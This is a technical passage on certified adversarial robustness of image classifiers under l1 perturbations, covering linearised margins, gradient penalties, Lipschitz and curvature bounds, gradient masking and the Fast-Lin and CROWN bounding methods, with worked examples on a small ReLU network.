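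The penalty effectively raises the threshold from δ to δ + εG. This requires a larger margin at the centre of the ball, which helps against small input changes. Each pair of adversarial example and rival has its own G, so the required margin is larger where the original network was more sensitive. With many constraints, these differences can change the direction of the solution. But the constraint gets no easier to satisfy if the new weights make the network less sensitive.

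*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) analyses training with a gradient penalty. It averages the loss at an input and the loss at its first-order worst perturbation of size ε, and proves that this average equals the original loss plus ε/2 times the dual norm of the loss's input gradient, up to an error that shrinks faster than ε. For an l1 ball, the dual norm is again the largest absolute entry. The formula resembles Zhao and Kronqvist's, but here the gradient depends on the weights being trained, so training can lower the total by making the network less sensitive.

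Recomputing the penalty in each round narrows the gap somewhat. If Zhao and Kronqvist's algorithm uses the strengthened form for its later cuts, as they suggest, a cut made at new weights contains the input gradient at those weights. If the network has become more sensitive, the penalty is then larger in the next round. However, every penalty is still a constant within each program.

### The mixed term

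Zhao and Kronqvist stop at first order. Going one order further, which their paper does not do, shows exactly what the constant penalty leaves out. With all derivatives taken at (x0; w0),

m(x0 + v; w0 + u) ≈ m + u · ∇_w m + v · ∇_x m + v · Hu + ½ v · Av + ½ u · Bu.

The matrix A holds the margin's second derivatives for pairs of inputs, B for pairs of weights, and H for one input and one weight. The entry of H in row k and column l is the rate at which the margin's slope in input k changes with weight l.

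The mixed term is v · Hu, where Hu is the first-order change in the input gradient when the weights move by u. The input gradient at the new weights is therefore roughly ∇_x m + Hu, but the strengthened constraint uses only ∇_x m.

For a ReLU network, the mixed term is often the main error near x0. As long as no ReLU switches on or off, the margin is linear in the input, so A is zero. If in addition only one layer's weights change, the margin is linear in those weights, so B is zero too. The mixed term is then the entire error of the linearised margin, and it is usually nonzero because a network multiplies its inputs by its weights.

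A first-order expansion omits the mixed term because it is the product of a small change in the inputs and a small change in the weights. But the penalty is also small, and the mixed term can be a sizeable fraction of it. If the new weights raise every entry of the input gradient by 20%, omitting the mixed term makes the penalty a sixth too small.

The example network shows this with one adjustable weight. Subtract 2.3 from its margin, so that it misclassifies the centre (1, 0), and let a be the output weight that multiplies the first ReLU:

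m(x; a) = a · relu(2x1 + x2) − 4 relu(2x2 − 1) − 2.3.

Originally a = 1, and the margin at (1, 0) is 2 − 2.3 = −0.3. Let (1, 0) play the part of the adversarial example, with radius 0.05 and threshold 0. Throughout this ball the first ReLU is on and the second is off. At the centre the margin rises by 2 for each unit of a, and its input gradient is (2, 1), so G = 2 and the penalty is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. The strengthened constraint is

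−0.3 + 2(a − 1) − 0.1 ≥ 0,

and the smallest change that satisfies it takes a to 1.2. At the centre the margin is now 0.1, as intended. At the vertex (0.95, 0) the linearised margin is exactly 0, but the real margin is

1.2 × 1.9 − 2.3 = −0.02,

so the network still misclassifies a point that the constraint was supposed to cover. The mixed term here is (a − 1)(2v1 + v2), where v1 and v2 are the changes in the two inputs. At this vertex it equals 0.2 × (−0.1) = −0.02, which accounts for the whole discrepancy.

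The penalty still helped. With ε = 0, the ordinary constraint stops at a = 1.15, where the margin at (0.95, 0) is −0.115. With the penalty, the network is correct out to a radius of about 0.042, most of the way to 0.05.

In the second round, at a = 1.2, the input gradient is (2.4, 1.2), the penalty rises to 0.12, and the new cut requires a ≥ 1.21. The third round requires a ≥ 1.2105, and the sequence converges to 2.3/1.9, or about 1.2105, the smallest weight that gives every point in the ball a margin of at least 0. Convergence is this fast largely because the example has one weight and no ReLU switches.

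The constant −2.3 can also change, by an amount b. The first strengthened constraint then becomes 2(a − 1) + b ≥ 0.4. The smallest overall change that satisfies it raises a by 0.16 and b by 0.08, which leaves a margin of −0.016 at the worst vertex, (0.95, 0). The margin is still negative because each unit of a adds 2 in the constraint but only 1.9 at that vertex. Raising b alone by 0.4 would bring the lowest margin on the ball to exactly 0, because b has no effect on sensitivity, but it would be a larger change.

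Keeping the mixed term corrects this. The constraint becomes

m + u · ∇_w m − ε · max |(∇_x m + Hu)_k| ≥ δ,

with the maximum over all input coordinates k. This looks harder, but it is equivalent to 2d linear inequalities in u, one for each vertex of the ball, so the quadratic program remains convex. In the example with a alone, it gives 1.2105 in a single round. The cost is in the number of constraints. An l1 ball around an MNIST image has 1,568 vertices, so the 450 cuts of one round would become 705,600, though a solver could begin with a few and add others only when a solution violates them. Even then the result would not be a certificate, because the constraint still omits the other second-order terms and the effects of switching ReLUs.

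### Fine-tuning on 10 to 50 adversarial examples

Zhao and Kronqvist tested the method on two convolutional networks for MNIST, CNNLight (about 41,000 parameters) and CNN (162,710), and on ResNet8, a small residual network for CIFAR-10 (174,970). To find adversarial examples, they ran projected gradient descent (PGD) on the training images. PGD repeatedly steps to raise the loss and moves the image back into the permitted ball whenever it leaves. They then kept the images with the worst violations, in equal numbers for each class, so a list of 10 has one per digit or object type.

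All the attacks used l-infinity balls, with a radius of 0.1 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The test attacks were PGD and the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM), both applied to the standard test images. The main runs used 20 rounds and no l1 penalty. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly, with ω = 0.2 for the fine-tuned networks.

| Network | Adversarial examples used | Clean images | Under FGSM | Under PGD |
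|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNLight | 0 | 97.81 | 12.38 | 3.74 |
| CNNLight | 10 | 97.68 | 59.80 | 43.56 |
| CNNLight | 50 | 97.90 | 69.10 | 59.08 |
| CNN | 0 | 98.55 | 15.67 | 4.02 |
| CNN | 10 | 98.46 | 61.54 | 45.73 |
| CNN | 50 | 98.46 | 74.77 | 65.94 |
| ResNet8 | 0 | 82.79 | 33.39 | 30.50 |
| ResNet8 | 10 | 82.20 | 36.71 | 36.36 |
| ResNet8 | 50 | 82.12 | 41.12 | 43.12 |

The MNIST gains are large for so little data. Ten examples raised CNN's accuracy under PGD from 4% to 46%, with almost no loss on clean images. Ordinary training with 50 adversarial examples added to the training set brought CNN to only 5.5% under PGD. It brought ResNet8 to 33.0%, but ResNet8's clean accuracy fell by more than seven points. So the benefit on MNIST comes from treating the examples as constraints, since adding them to the training data did very little.

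The constraint on the training loss held only loosely. For the CNN with 50 examples and ω = 0.2, the loss rose from 0.0197 to 0.0290, though clean accuracy hardly changed. A larger ω limits this increase but reduces robustness. At ω = 0.4, the loss was 0.0262, but accuracy under PGD fell from 65.94% to 57.70%.

The CIFAR-10 results are weaker evidence. PGD took three steps of 3/255 each, so it could move a pixel by at most 9/255 and had little room to change direction before reaching the limit of 8/255. For every ResNet8 fine-tuned with 20 or more adversarial examples, the single-step attack succeeded more often than PGD. A well-tuned multi-step attack should do at least as well as a single-step one, so a stronger attack would probably lower these accuracies.

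Zhao and Kronqvist computed no certificate for any image, before or after fine-tuning. Mixed-integer programming could in principle decide whether a fine-tuned network is robust, but Kronqvist says in the lecture that the basic formulation works well for networks with a few hundred nodes, and CNN has about 4,800 ReLUs.

Fine-tuning was slow for networks of this size. On a laptop processor, CNNLight took between 44 minutes and 3.3 hours depending on the number of adversarial examples, CNN between 2.1 and 9 hours, and ResNet8 between 19 and 30 hours. For CNN with 50 examples, the first quadratic program took 30 seconds and the twentieth took 51 minutes. For ResNet8, most of the time went into scoring candidates, because each evaluation of the training loss took more than four and a half minutes and the algorithm needed about 200. These evaluations are independent, so they could run in parallel.

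### Radius 0.05 against radius 0

The first version of the paper left the l1 penalty out of its experiments. In it, Zhao and Kronqvist said only that the penalty seemed to reduce the violation faster without significantly changing the final result. The revised version directly compares ε = 0.05 with ε = 0, with 50 adversarial examples and ω = 0.

In both runs the total violation fell from about 250 to about 25 within three rounds. From then until round 20 it was always lower with the penalty. Accuracy under PGD was similar in the two runs. The paper sees some promise in this and suggests that a well-chosen ε might do better, but it keeps ε = 0 for the main experiments because the penalty adds a parameter to tune "without any clear benefits".

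A higher threshold would also have produced the lower violation. The penalty trains the network towards a larger lead at each adversarial example, and the violation measures how far the network falls short at those same examples. Raising δ alone might have had the same effect, but the paper doesn't include a run with a larger δ and no penalty, which would have settled this.

Accuracy under attack barely changed, which is also unsurprising. An l1 radius of 0.05 amounts to about 13 brightness steps out of 255 on a single MNIST pixel, whereas the l-infinity attack in the tests could change all 784 pixels by 0.1 each, an l1 total of 78.4. The tests included no attacks inside the small l1 balls, which would have tested the penalty more directly.

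## Check whether the linearised margin is a guarantee

Over the l1 ball of radius 0.9 around (1, 0), the example network's linearised margin never falls below 0.2, but the true margin at (1, 0.9) is −0.3. The weights are fixed, so the mixed term contributes nothing and the rival's ReLU causes the whole error. The linearisation sets the rival's score to zero everywhere, but at (1, 0.9) the score is 3.2, which is the difference between the linearised margin of 2.9 and the true margin of −0.3.

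Once the radius exceeds 0.5, the ball contains points where that ReLU is on. The tangent's lowest value, 2 − 2ε, is still the correct minimum up to radius 0.8, because the worst point is (1 − ε, 0), where the ReLU is off. Between 0.8 and 6/7 it is too high but has the right sign. Between 6/7 and 1 it is positive although the ball contains adversarial examples. These errors can't be detected from the vertex formula, because the calculation at radius 0.9 looks just like the one at 0.7.

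The margin is concave on these balls, so its tangent never lies below it. The linear bound can therefore err only by overestimating the worst-case margin, which makes the network look more robust than it is. If a margin is convex on the ball, the vertex formula gives a valid lower bound, because the tangent never lies above the margin. Most margins are neither concave nor convex, so a guarantee also requires a bound on the linearisation error.

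### The remainder

Write the margin as its tangent plus a remainder R:

m(x0 + v) = m(x0) + v · ∇m(x0) + R(v).

Let G again be the largest absolute entry of the gradient at the centre. If R(v) is at least −ρ for every v in the ball, the margin is at least

m(x0) − εG − ρ

throughout the ball. If this number is positive, it is a certificate.

*Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (2026) follows this plan for networks whose inputs and outputs are whole functions, such as temperature fields. At each activation, it splits the effect of an input change into a linear part and a remainder, and bounds the remainder over all permitted changes. Keeping the linear part intact lets positive and negative effects cancel across layers. According to the paper, the bound on the remainder makes the result "a rigorous certificate rather than a local linear approximation".

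In the example, the remainder is −4 relu(2x2 − 1). Over a ball of radius ε between 0.5 and 1, x2 is at most ε, so the remainder is at least −4(2ε − 1). The margin is therefore at least 2 − 2ε − 4(2ε − 1) = 6 − 10ε, which is positive up to radius 0.6. This is well short of the true radius of 6/7, because the bound adds the worst tangent value, at (1 − ε, 0), to the worst remainder, at (1, ε), although no single input has both.

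### Keep the ball inside one linear region

If no ReLU switches inside the ball, the remainder is zero and the vertex formula gives the exact minimum. The vertex test of Lee and colleagues checks this by comparing the activation pattern (which ReLUs are on or off) at the 2d vertices. The test works because linear regions are convex. For a fixed pattern, the input of every first-layer ReLU is linear in x, so each ReLU keeps its state only on one side of a flat boundary. With the first layer fixed, the same holds for the second layer, and so on. The linear region is therefore an intersection of half-spaces, which is always convex.

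At radius 0.4, the example's four vertices give these ReLU inputs:

| Vertex | 2x1 + x2 | 2x2 − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0) | 1.2 | −1 |
| (1.4, 0) | 2.8 | −1 |
| (1, 0.4) | 2.4 | −0.2 |
| (1, −0.4) | 1.6 | −1.8 |

At radius 0.4, the first ReLU is on and the second is off at all four vertices, so the network is linear on the ball and its lowest margin is exactly 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 1.2. At radius 0.6, the second ReLU's input at the vertex (1, 0.6) is 2x2 − 1 = 0.2, so that ReLU turns on and the test fails.

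This test is sound, unlike the test of the margin's sign at the vertices. For the margin |x1 + x2 − 0.5| − 0.1, it correctly fails at radius 0.9, because the ReLUs that compute the absolute value have different states at (0.9, 0) and (−0.9, 0). The test has to include every layer because, if earlier ReLUs switch, a deeper ReLU can be on at all the vertices and off somewhere between them.

Lee and colleagues find the largest ball that passes by running a binary search along each of the 2d directions and keeping the shortest distance. A formula gives the same radius. If z is a ReLU's input at the centre, that ReLU cannot switch within an l1 distance of |z| divided by the largest absolute entry of z's gradient. This is the vertex formula applied to the ReLU's input instead of the margin. The radius is the smallest of these distances over all ReLUs. In the example, the distances are 2/2 = 1 and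 1/2, so the network is linear on every ball of radius below 0.5.

The formula needs the gradient of every ReLU's input, and a separate backward pass for each one is slow. Lee and colleagues instead freeze the activation pattern, which turns the network into a linear one, and run it on the zero input and on d inputs that each have a single 1. Subtracting the zero input's results from the others gives all the gradients at once. In their MNIST training runs this was about 12 times faster than backward passes.

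However, linear regions are tiny. For an ordinary four-layer MNIST network with 98% accuracy, Lee and colleagues measured a median l1 radius of 0.0053 over the 10,000 test images, and no two images shared a region. Three quarters of the radii were below about 0.011, and the largest was 0.087. Zhao and Kronqvist tested their penalty at an l1 radius of 0.05. Their networks are different, but if the regions are similar in size, most balls of that radius would cross a region boundary, and the linearised margin would be inexact even before any weight changed.

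Training can enlarge the regions. Lee and colleagues add a term to the loss that pushes ReLU inputs away from zero and keeps their gradients small. The median radius rose to 0.053 with accuracy still at 98%, and to 0.159 with accuracy one percentage point lower. A larger region makes the vertex formula valid over a larger ball, but the network may still not be robust, because the gradient inside the region can be steep.

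### Follow the ball across several regions

When the ball crosses region boundaries, a program can examine the regions one after another. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) presents one such program, GeoCert. It starts in the region that contains the centre and computes the distance to each facet (a flat piece of the region's boundary). It queues the facets, nearest first. If the nearest facet lies on the decision boundary, where the margin is zero, its distance is the exact robust radius and the search ends. Otherwise the program crosses the facet, adds the new region's facets to the queue, and repeats.

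In the example, the starting region has two facets. One lies on the line x2 = 1/2, at l1 distance 0.5, and the other on the line 2x1 + x2 = 0, at distance 1. GeoCert crosses the nearer facet, where the margin is still positive. Beyond it, the rival's ReLU is on and the margin is 2x1 − 7x2 + 4, which reaches zero at (1, 6/7), at distance 6/7. This is now the smallest distance in the queue and it belongs to the decision boundary, so the robust radius is 6/7.

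Taking facets in order of distance works because neighbouring linear regions of a ReLU network meet along complete shared faces, as Jordan and colleagues prove. Crossing a facet usually switches a single ReLU on or off. The distance at the front of the queue is always a valid lower bound on the robust radius, so a user can stop the program early and still have a certificate for that distance. In the example, stopping after one step would certify radius 0.5.

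For an l1 ball, finding the distance to each facet takes a linear program, and a region can have as many facets as the network has ReLUs. Jordan and colleagues solve fewer linear programs by using any adversarial example they already know. Its distance is an upper limit on the robust radius, so facets beyond it need no linear program. They also score each facet by adding to its distance the margin at its nearest point divided by a bound on how steeply the margin can fall. In the example, no gradient entry exceeds 8 in absolute value anywhere, so the search starts with a lower bound of 2/8 = 0.25. The first facet's score is 0.5 + 2.5/8, or about 0.81, so the lower bound is close to 6/7 before the search has crossed any facet.

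Jordan and colleagues tested GeoCert on l2 and l-infinity balls only. Their networks had 40 to 70 hidden ReLUs and distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. Mixed-integer programming found the same exact radii faster. For one network under the l2 norm, it took 5.8 seconds and GeoCert took 21.9. On a harder network, with five minutes per image, GeoCert gave a larger lower bound on every image. Some of that difference comes from the coarse grid used in the mixed-integer runs, which tried only the radii 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on, and so could return 2.0 where GeoCert returned 2.25.

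The networks are small because, without the steepness bound, GeoCert has to visit every region that intersects the ball up to the robust radius. If the typical region around an MNIST image ends at an l1 distance of 0.005 and the nearest adversarial example is several units away, there are far too many regions in between to visit.

### Bound the gradient over the whole ball

A cheaper approach ignores where the regions are and asks how steep the margin can get anywhere in the ball. Suppose no gradient entry exceeds L in absolute value at any point of the ball. Along the straight path from x0 to x0 + v, the margin changes at the rate v · ∇m, which by Hölder's inequality is never below −L times the l1 norm of v. The path stays in the ball because the ball is convex, so

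m(x0 + v) ≥ m(x0) − εL.

L is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much a function can change per unit of distance. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reviews the general result that the smallest such constant on a convex set equals the largest gradient norm there. Subgradients replace the gradient at the kinks of a ReLU network.

The formula looks like the vertex formula with G replaced by L, but the example shows how loose the resulting bound can be. At radius 0.6, the first ReLU is on throughout the ball and the second may be on or off, so the gradient is (2, 1) or (2, −7). Hence L = 7 and the bound is 2 − 0.6 × 7 = −2.2, which is valid but too loose to be useful, since the true minimum is 0.8. The slope of −7 applies only beyond x2 = 1/2, the last sixth of the way from the centre to the vertex (1, 0.6), but the bound uses it for the whole distance.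 As the radius passes 0.5, the bound drops from 1 to −1.5.

| Radius | True lowest margin | Tangent alone | Tangent with remainder bound | Gradient bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | −2.2 |
| 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.2 | −3.0 | −4.3 |

For larger networks, *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* computes L with Fast-Lip, which sorts the ReLUs into those that are on throughout the ball, those that are off throughout, and those that could be either. With one hidden layer, each gradient entry is a sum with one term per ReLU that is on. To get the entry's highest possible value, Fast-Lip takes the terms for ReLUs that are always on and adds the positive terms for those that could be either. To get the lowest, it adds the negative ones instead. For deeper networks, it repeats this layer by layer, carrying the ranges from each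 layer to the next.

Fast-Lip suits l1 balls better than other balls. It finds the worst activation pattern for each gradient entry separately, and these patterns may differ between entries. The bound for an l1 attack uses only the largest entry, so it relies on a single pattern. For an l-infinity attack, the bound sums all the entries and can therefore combine patterns that cannot occur together.

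The measured results are consistent with this. On an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 1,024 ReLUs, Fast-Lip certified an average l1 radius of 5.10 over 100 images. Fast-Lin, the same paper's method based on linear bounds for relaxed ReLUs, certified 3.88, and a much slower linear program certified 4.47. Under l-infinity, Fast-Lip was the weakest of the three. It also lost its l1 advantage when the network had a second hidden layer, where its average radius fell to 2.26, against 2.60 for Fast-Lin, as the ranges widened from layer to layer. On both networks, the best attacks needed average l1 changes of more than 17, so robustness remained undetermined across a wide range of radii between the certificates and the attacks.

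Multiplying one norm per layer gives a Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs and takes almost no computation. On the same two networks, this product certified l1 radii of only 0.36 and 0.011. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) describes such global bounds as typically too loose to be informative, and notes that computing even a local constant exactly is NP-complete. Some networks are built with a limit on their steepness, which avoids much of this looseness.

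Restricting the architecture does not always make the exact constant easy to compute. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026) shows that the global Euclidean constant is intractable even for very simple networks that are convex in their input and have no bias terms. But the l1 constant of such a network f is easy to compute. Convexity and the lack of biases imply that f(x) − f(y) ≤ f(x − y), and a convex function reaches its maximum over the l1 ball at a vertex. The constant is therefore the largest value of f at the 2d vertices of the unit ball around zero. This result is less useful for margins, because a margin is a difference of two scores and is seldom convex.

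Recent work on local constants mostly uses the l2 norm. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) takes a method that bounds the constant with one large semidefinite program, an optimisation problem over matrices, and splits it into one small problem per layer, so computation time grows linearly with depth. At each layer, it calculates how steep each activation can be for inputs in the chosen region and passes this on to the next layer. As the region shrinks, the bounds approach the norm of the derivative at its centre, which is the best possible value there.

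Such a bound also holds on the l1 ball of the same radius, which lies inside the l2 ball. But an l2 constant may give a very weak l1 certificate, because the l2 norm of a gradient can be up to √d times its largest entry, a factor of 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. Xu and Sivaranjani also allow bounds for chosen input coordinates. An l1 certificate needs a bound on the largest sensitivity to any single coordinate, which one could in principle get by bounding each coordinate's sensitivity and taking the maximum, but that would take d runs.

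### Bound the curvature of a smooth network

For networks with smooth activations, such as tanh, the second derivatives limit the error of the margin's tangent. If every entry of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the inputs, is at most M in absolute value throughout the ball, the error is at most Mε²/2.

To prove this, follow the margin along the path from the centre and let φ(t) = m(x0 + tv), with t running from 0 to 1. The second derivative φ″(t) is the sum of H_kl v_k v_l over all pairs of coordinates k and l, where H is the Hessian at x0 + tv. Therefore

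|φ″(t)| ≤ M · Σ |v_k||v_l| = M(|v1| + … + |vd|)² ≤ Mε².

Taylor's formula with an integral remainder gives

R(v) = φ(1) − φ(0) − φ′(0) = ∫ (1 − t) φ″(t) dt,

with the integral taken from 0 to 1. The weight 1 − t integrates to 1/2, so |R(v)| ≤ Mε²/2, and the margin is at least

m(x0) − εG − Mε²/2.

We can apply the bound to a smooth version of the example network by replacing relu(t) with softplus, ln(1 + e^t). At (1, 0) the margin becomes about 0.874 and the gradient about (1.76, −1.27), so the tangent alone gives a safe radius of 0.874/1.76, or 0.496. The true radius is about 0.434, so the tangent again overestimates it. The second derivative of softplus never exceeds 1/4, and the largest Hessian entry comes from the rival's score and is at most 4 × 2² × 1/4 = 4. With M = 4, the lower bound stays positive up to radius 0.354.

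The same calculation fails for a ReLU, because its kink has no finite second derivative, and it nearly fails for close approximations to a ReLU. Making the softplus bend ten times as sharply, which brings it closer to a ReLU, raises M from 4 to 40.

*Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) arranges bounds of this kind in a hierarchy. The lowest level uses only the function's value and a Lipschitz constant. The next adds the gradient and a bound on curvature. The highest adds the Hessian at the centre and a bound on how fast the Hessian changes, which leaves an error proportional to ε³. The paper states the bounds for l2 and l-infinity balls, but the same proof gives the l1 versions, with the largest entries in place of the norms.

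Over an l1 ball, the gradient-based bound m(x0) − εG − Mε²/2 is at least as good as the Lipschitz bound m(x0) − εL whenever ε ≤ 2(L − G)/M. For the smooth example, L = 8 holds everywhere, so the threshold is about 3.1, far beyond any radius of interest. The Lipschitz constant alone certifies a radius of 0.109, and the gradient increases this to 0.354. Adding the Hessian at the centre raises it only to about 0.366. Most of the remaining gap arises because the bound combines the slope of the steepest coordinate, x1, with the curvature of the most curved one, x2, although an attacker must divide a single budget between them.

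Entesari and Fazlyab split off the slope and curvature terms in the same way, and in their experiments tighter numerical methods gained little for the extra computation. They tested the hierarchy on a simulated quadrotor controlled by a small tanh network with six inputs, and used branch and bound to track the states it could reach over one second. At a tolerance of 0.01, the second-order bound cut the number of branches from 908,000 to 120,000 and the time from 320 to 109 seconds. At 0.001, it still cut the branches by almost three quarters, but the time only fell from 555 to 531 seconds, which is less than the variation between runs. The Hessian grows with the square of the number of inputs, so for an MNIST image it would have more than 600,000 entries.

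In a deep network, the remainder passes through many layers. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) gives the total remainder of a function f applied to the output of a function g as g's remainder multiplied by the derivative of f, plus f's own remainder at g's output. Early errors therefore grow or shrink with the slopes of the later layers. A program that applies this rule has to bound f's remainder over the whole range of g's outputs, so a single evaluation at the centre is not enough.

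A certificate can also fail because it accounts for the loss's curvature but omits its slope. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) finds this mistake in a published certificate for how much a classifier's loss can rise when its features, the inputs to its last layer, change. For a permitted rise of 0.0001, the published formula certified a radius of 0.0299, but the paper gives a change of length 0.01 that raises the loss by 0.00232, 23 times the limit. The formula would be right only if the loss had no slope at the starting point.

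The repair restores the gradient term and bounds the curvature by D²/4, where D measures the largest difference between two classes' weight vectors. The bound holds because the curvature of the loss in any direction is the variance of the scores' rates of change, weighted by the predicted class probabilities, and a variance is at most a quarter of the squared range. The result covers changes to the features, so a guarantee about images also requires a valid bound on how far the features can move when the image changes.

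### Small gradients that mislead

A small gradient at the centre is no evidence of robustness. Suppose we replace the margin m in the original example network with tanh(3m). This has the same sign as m at every input, so the predictions and the true robust radius of 6/7 stay the same. But m is 2 at the centre, and tanh is almost flat at 3 × 2 = 6. The new margin there is 0.99999 and its largest gradient entry is about 0.00015, so the safe radius computed from the tangent rises from 1 to about 6,800.

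Researchers call this gradient masking. It happens when a network's gradients become small or uninformative while its decision boundary stays where it was. It can also happen in a ReLU network. The margin 1 − 10 relu(x1 − 0.1) has a gradient of zero at x1 = 0, so its tangent is constant and gives an infinite safe radius, but the margin turns negative once x1 passes 0.2. A bound on the gradient over the whole ball avoids this error. For tanh(3m) on the ball of radius 0.9, the largest gradient entry is 21, reached on the decision boundary, so the bound correctly fails to certify the ball.

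Masking would weaken Zhao and Kronqvist's penalty, which depends on the gradient at a single point. At radius 0.05 in the example, replacing m with tanh(3m) shrinks the penalty from 0.1 to about 0.000007. Softmax probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1, so using them as scores can have the same effect without any deliberate defence. Zhao and Kronqvist describe their scores as classification confidences, but the total violation of about 250 over 50 adversarial examples is too large for probabilities, so this saturation does not seem to affect their results.

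Masked gradients also mislead gradient-based attacks. A common sign of masking is that a single-step attack succeeds more often than a multi-step one. This happened with most of the fine-tuned ResNet8 networks, but the multi-step attack used only three steps, which could explain the result without any masking. An attack that does not use gradients would help distinguish between these explanations.

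Sampling gradients at other points of the ball, as CLEVER does, is better than using only the gradient at the centre, but it can miss a steep region. On the ball of radius 0.6, the region of the example where the rival's ReLU is on makes up 1/72 of the area, so a few hundred random points would probably include one there. If the network had 784 inputs and ignored all but the first two, the same region would make up less than 10^-610 of the ball's volume. Uniform sampling would then almost certainly find only the gradient (2, 1).

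## Replace the tangent with lines that bound the network

A certificate requires replacing the tangent with a linear function that lies below the margin everywhere in the ball. Two algorithms from 2018, Fast-Lin and CROWN, construct such a function. Fast-Lin handles ReLU networks. In *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) generalised it to CROWN, which gives tighter bounds and also covers smooth activations such as tanh. Both algorithms identify which ReLUs can switch inside the ball, enclose each of those between two lines, and leave the rest of the network unchanged.

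### Bound the input of each ReLU

In the example network, the inputs to the two ReLUs are z1 = 2x1 + x2 and z2 = 2x2 − 1, and the margin is relu(z1) − 4 relu(z2). Both inputs are linear in x, so the vertex formula gives their exact ranges over the l1 ball. z1 is 2 at the centre and its largest coefficient is 2, so at radius 0.6 it ranges from 0.8 to 3.2. By the same calculation, z2 ranges from −2.2 to 0.2. The first ReLU is therefore on throughout the ball, while the second is on in part of the ball and off in the rest.

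The l1 norm first matters here. Over the l-infinity ball of the same radius, z1 could fall to 0.2, because an attacker could lower both coordinates by the full radius at once.

Interval propagation carries only these ranges forward and needs less computation than the other ways to continue. The first ReLU outputs at least 0.8 and the second at most 0.2, so the margin is at least 0.8 − 4 × 0.2 = 0.0, which is just too low for a certificate. This bound equals the earlier one from the tangent and its remainder, and both fall short of the true minimum of 0.8 because no single input gives both ReLUs their worst values. Interval propagation takes about as much computation as running the network twice. It benefits from the l1 norm only in the first layer, because after that it treats every set of values as a box.

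### Enclose the undecided ReLU between two lines

Suppose a ReLU's input z runs from l to u, with l negative and u positive. The ReLU is convex, so on this range it lies on or below the straight line that joins its values at the two ends:

relu(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The ReLU also lies on or above the line az for any slope a from 0 to 1. For the example's second ReLU, the upper line is (z2 + 2.2)/12, or x2/6 + 0.1 in terms of the input.

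The margin subtracts four times this ReLU, so a lower bound on the margin needs the upper line. Substituting it gives

m(x) ≥ 2x1 + x2 − 4(x2/6 + 0.1) = 2x1 + x2/3 − 0.4,

which holds at every point of the ball. Now the vertex formula applies. The right-hand side is 1.6 at the centre and its largest coefficient is 2, so its lowest value is 1.6 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.4. This is a certificate.

At radius 0.9, the same steps give the lower function 2x1 − 7x2/9 − 1.6, whose lowest value is −1.4. Interval propagation gives −3.0, and the true minimum is −0.3. Both bounds are correctly negative, like the true minimum, while the tangent wrongly gives +0.2.

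For any radius ε between 0.5 and 1, the linear bound is 4 − 6ε. It certifies radii up to 2/3, while interval propagation certifies radii up to 0.6 and the true radius is 6/7. A larger network has no such simple formula, because the ranges of the ReLU inputs change with ε, and the lines change with them. Programs therefore use binary search to look for the largest certified radius.

Combining the two scores before the minimisation gives a tighter bound. If a program bounds them separately, the correct score is at least 0.8 and the rival's is at most 0.8, so the bound on their difference falls back to 0.0. In this example, that loses the whole advantage over interval propagation. Both 2018 papers recommend combining the scores, which only requires subtracting the rival's row of last-layer weights from the correct class's row.

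### Work backwards through a deeper network

In a deeper network, the calculation starts at the margin and moves towards the input. The margin is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's ReLUs plus a constant. The program replaces each ReLU that has a positive coefficient with its lower line and each ReLU that has a negative coefficient with its upper line, so none of these replacements can raise the sum. The result is linear in the inputs of those ReLUs, which are weighted sums of the previous layer's ReLUs, so the program can repeat the step. When it reaches the network's input, it has a function h0 + c1v1 + … + cdvd that lies below the margin, and the bound is h0 − ε · max |ck|.

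The lines require a range for each ReLU's input. The program computes these ranges one layer at a time, treating each ReLU's input as the output of a shorter network. It therefore applies the vertex formula at every layer. For a network with m layers of n neurons each, Zhang and colleagues put the total time at order m²n³. One pass back to the input takes order mn³, and every layer needs its own pass. On a single processor core, CROWN bounded networks with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute.

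Other activations need different lines. The tanh function is concave above zero and convex below it. If a neuron's input stays positive, any tangent to tanh in that range lies above the function, and the line joining the ends of the curve over the input range lies below it. If the input stays negative, the tangent lies below the function and the joining line lies above it. If the range includes zero, CROWN uses lines that pass through one end of the curve and are tangent to it on the other side of zero, and it finds the tangent points numerically.

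### Choose the slope of the lower line

Fast-Lin gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, u/(u − l). Both lines then produce the same coefficients on the input, so one backward pass gives both an upper and a lower bound. But the lower line falls below zero for negative z, where the ReLU is zero, and this can loosen the bounds. At radius 0.6, the largest margin of the example network is 3.2. Interval propagation gives exactly this value, while Fast-Lin gives an upper bound of 3.53. In a deeper network, loose upper bounds like this one affect the lines in later layers.

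CROWN sets the lower line's slope, a, to minimise the area between the line and the ReLU. That area is al²/2 on the negative side and (1 − a)u²/2 on the positive side, so the total is smallest at a = 1 if u is larger than |l| and at a = 0 if u is smaller. For the example's second ReLU, a is 0, and the upper bound on the margin becomes 3.2.

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on ordinary ReLU networks. The table gives average certified l1 radii over 100 test images. It includes Fast-Lip, which bounds the gradient over the whole ball.

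| Network | Fast-Lip | Fast-Lin | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, three hidden layers of 1,024 | 0.73 | 1.58 | 1.88 |
| CIFAR-10, six hidden layers of 1,024 | 0.09 | 0.86 | 1.09 |

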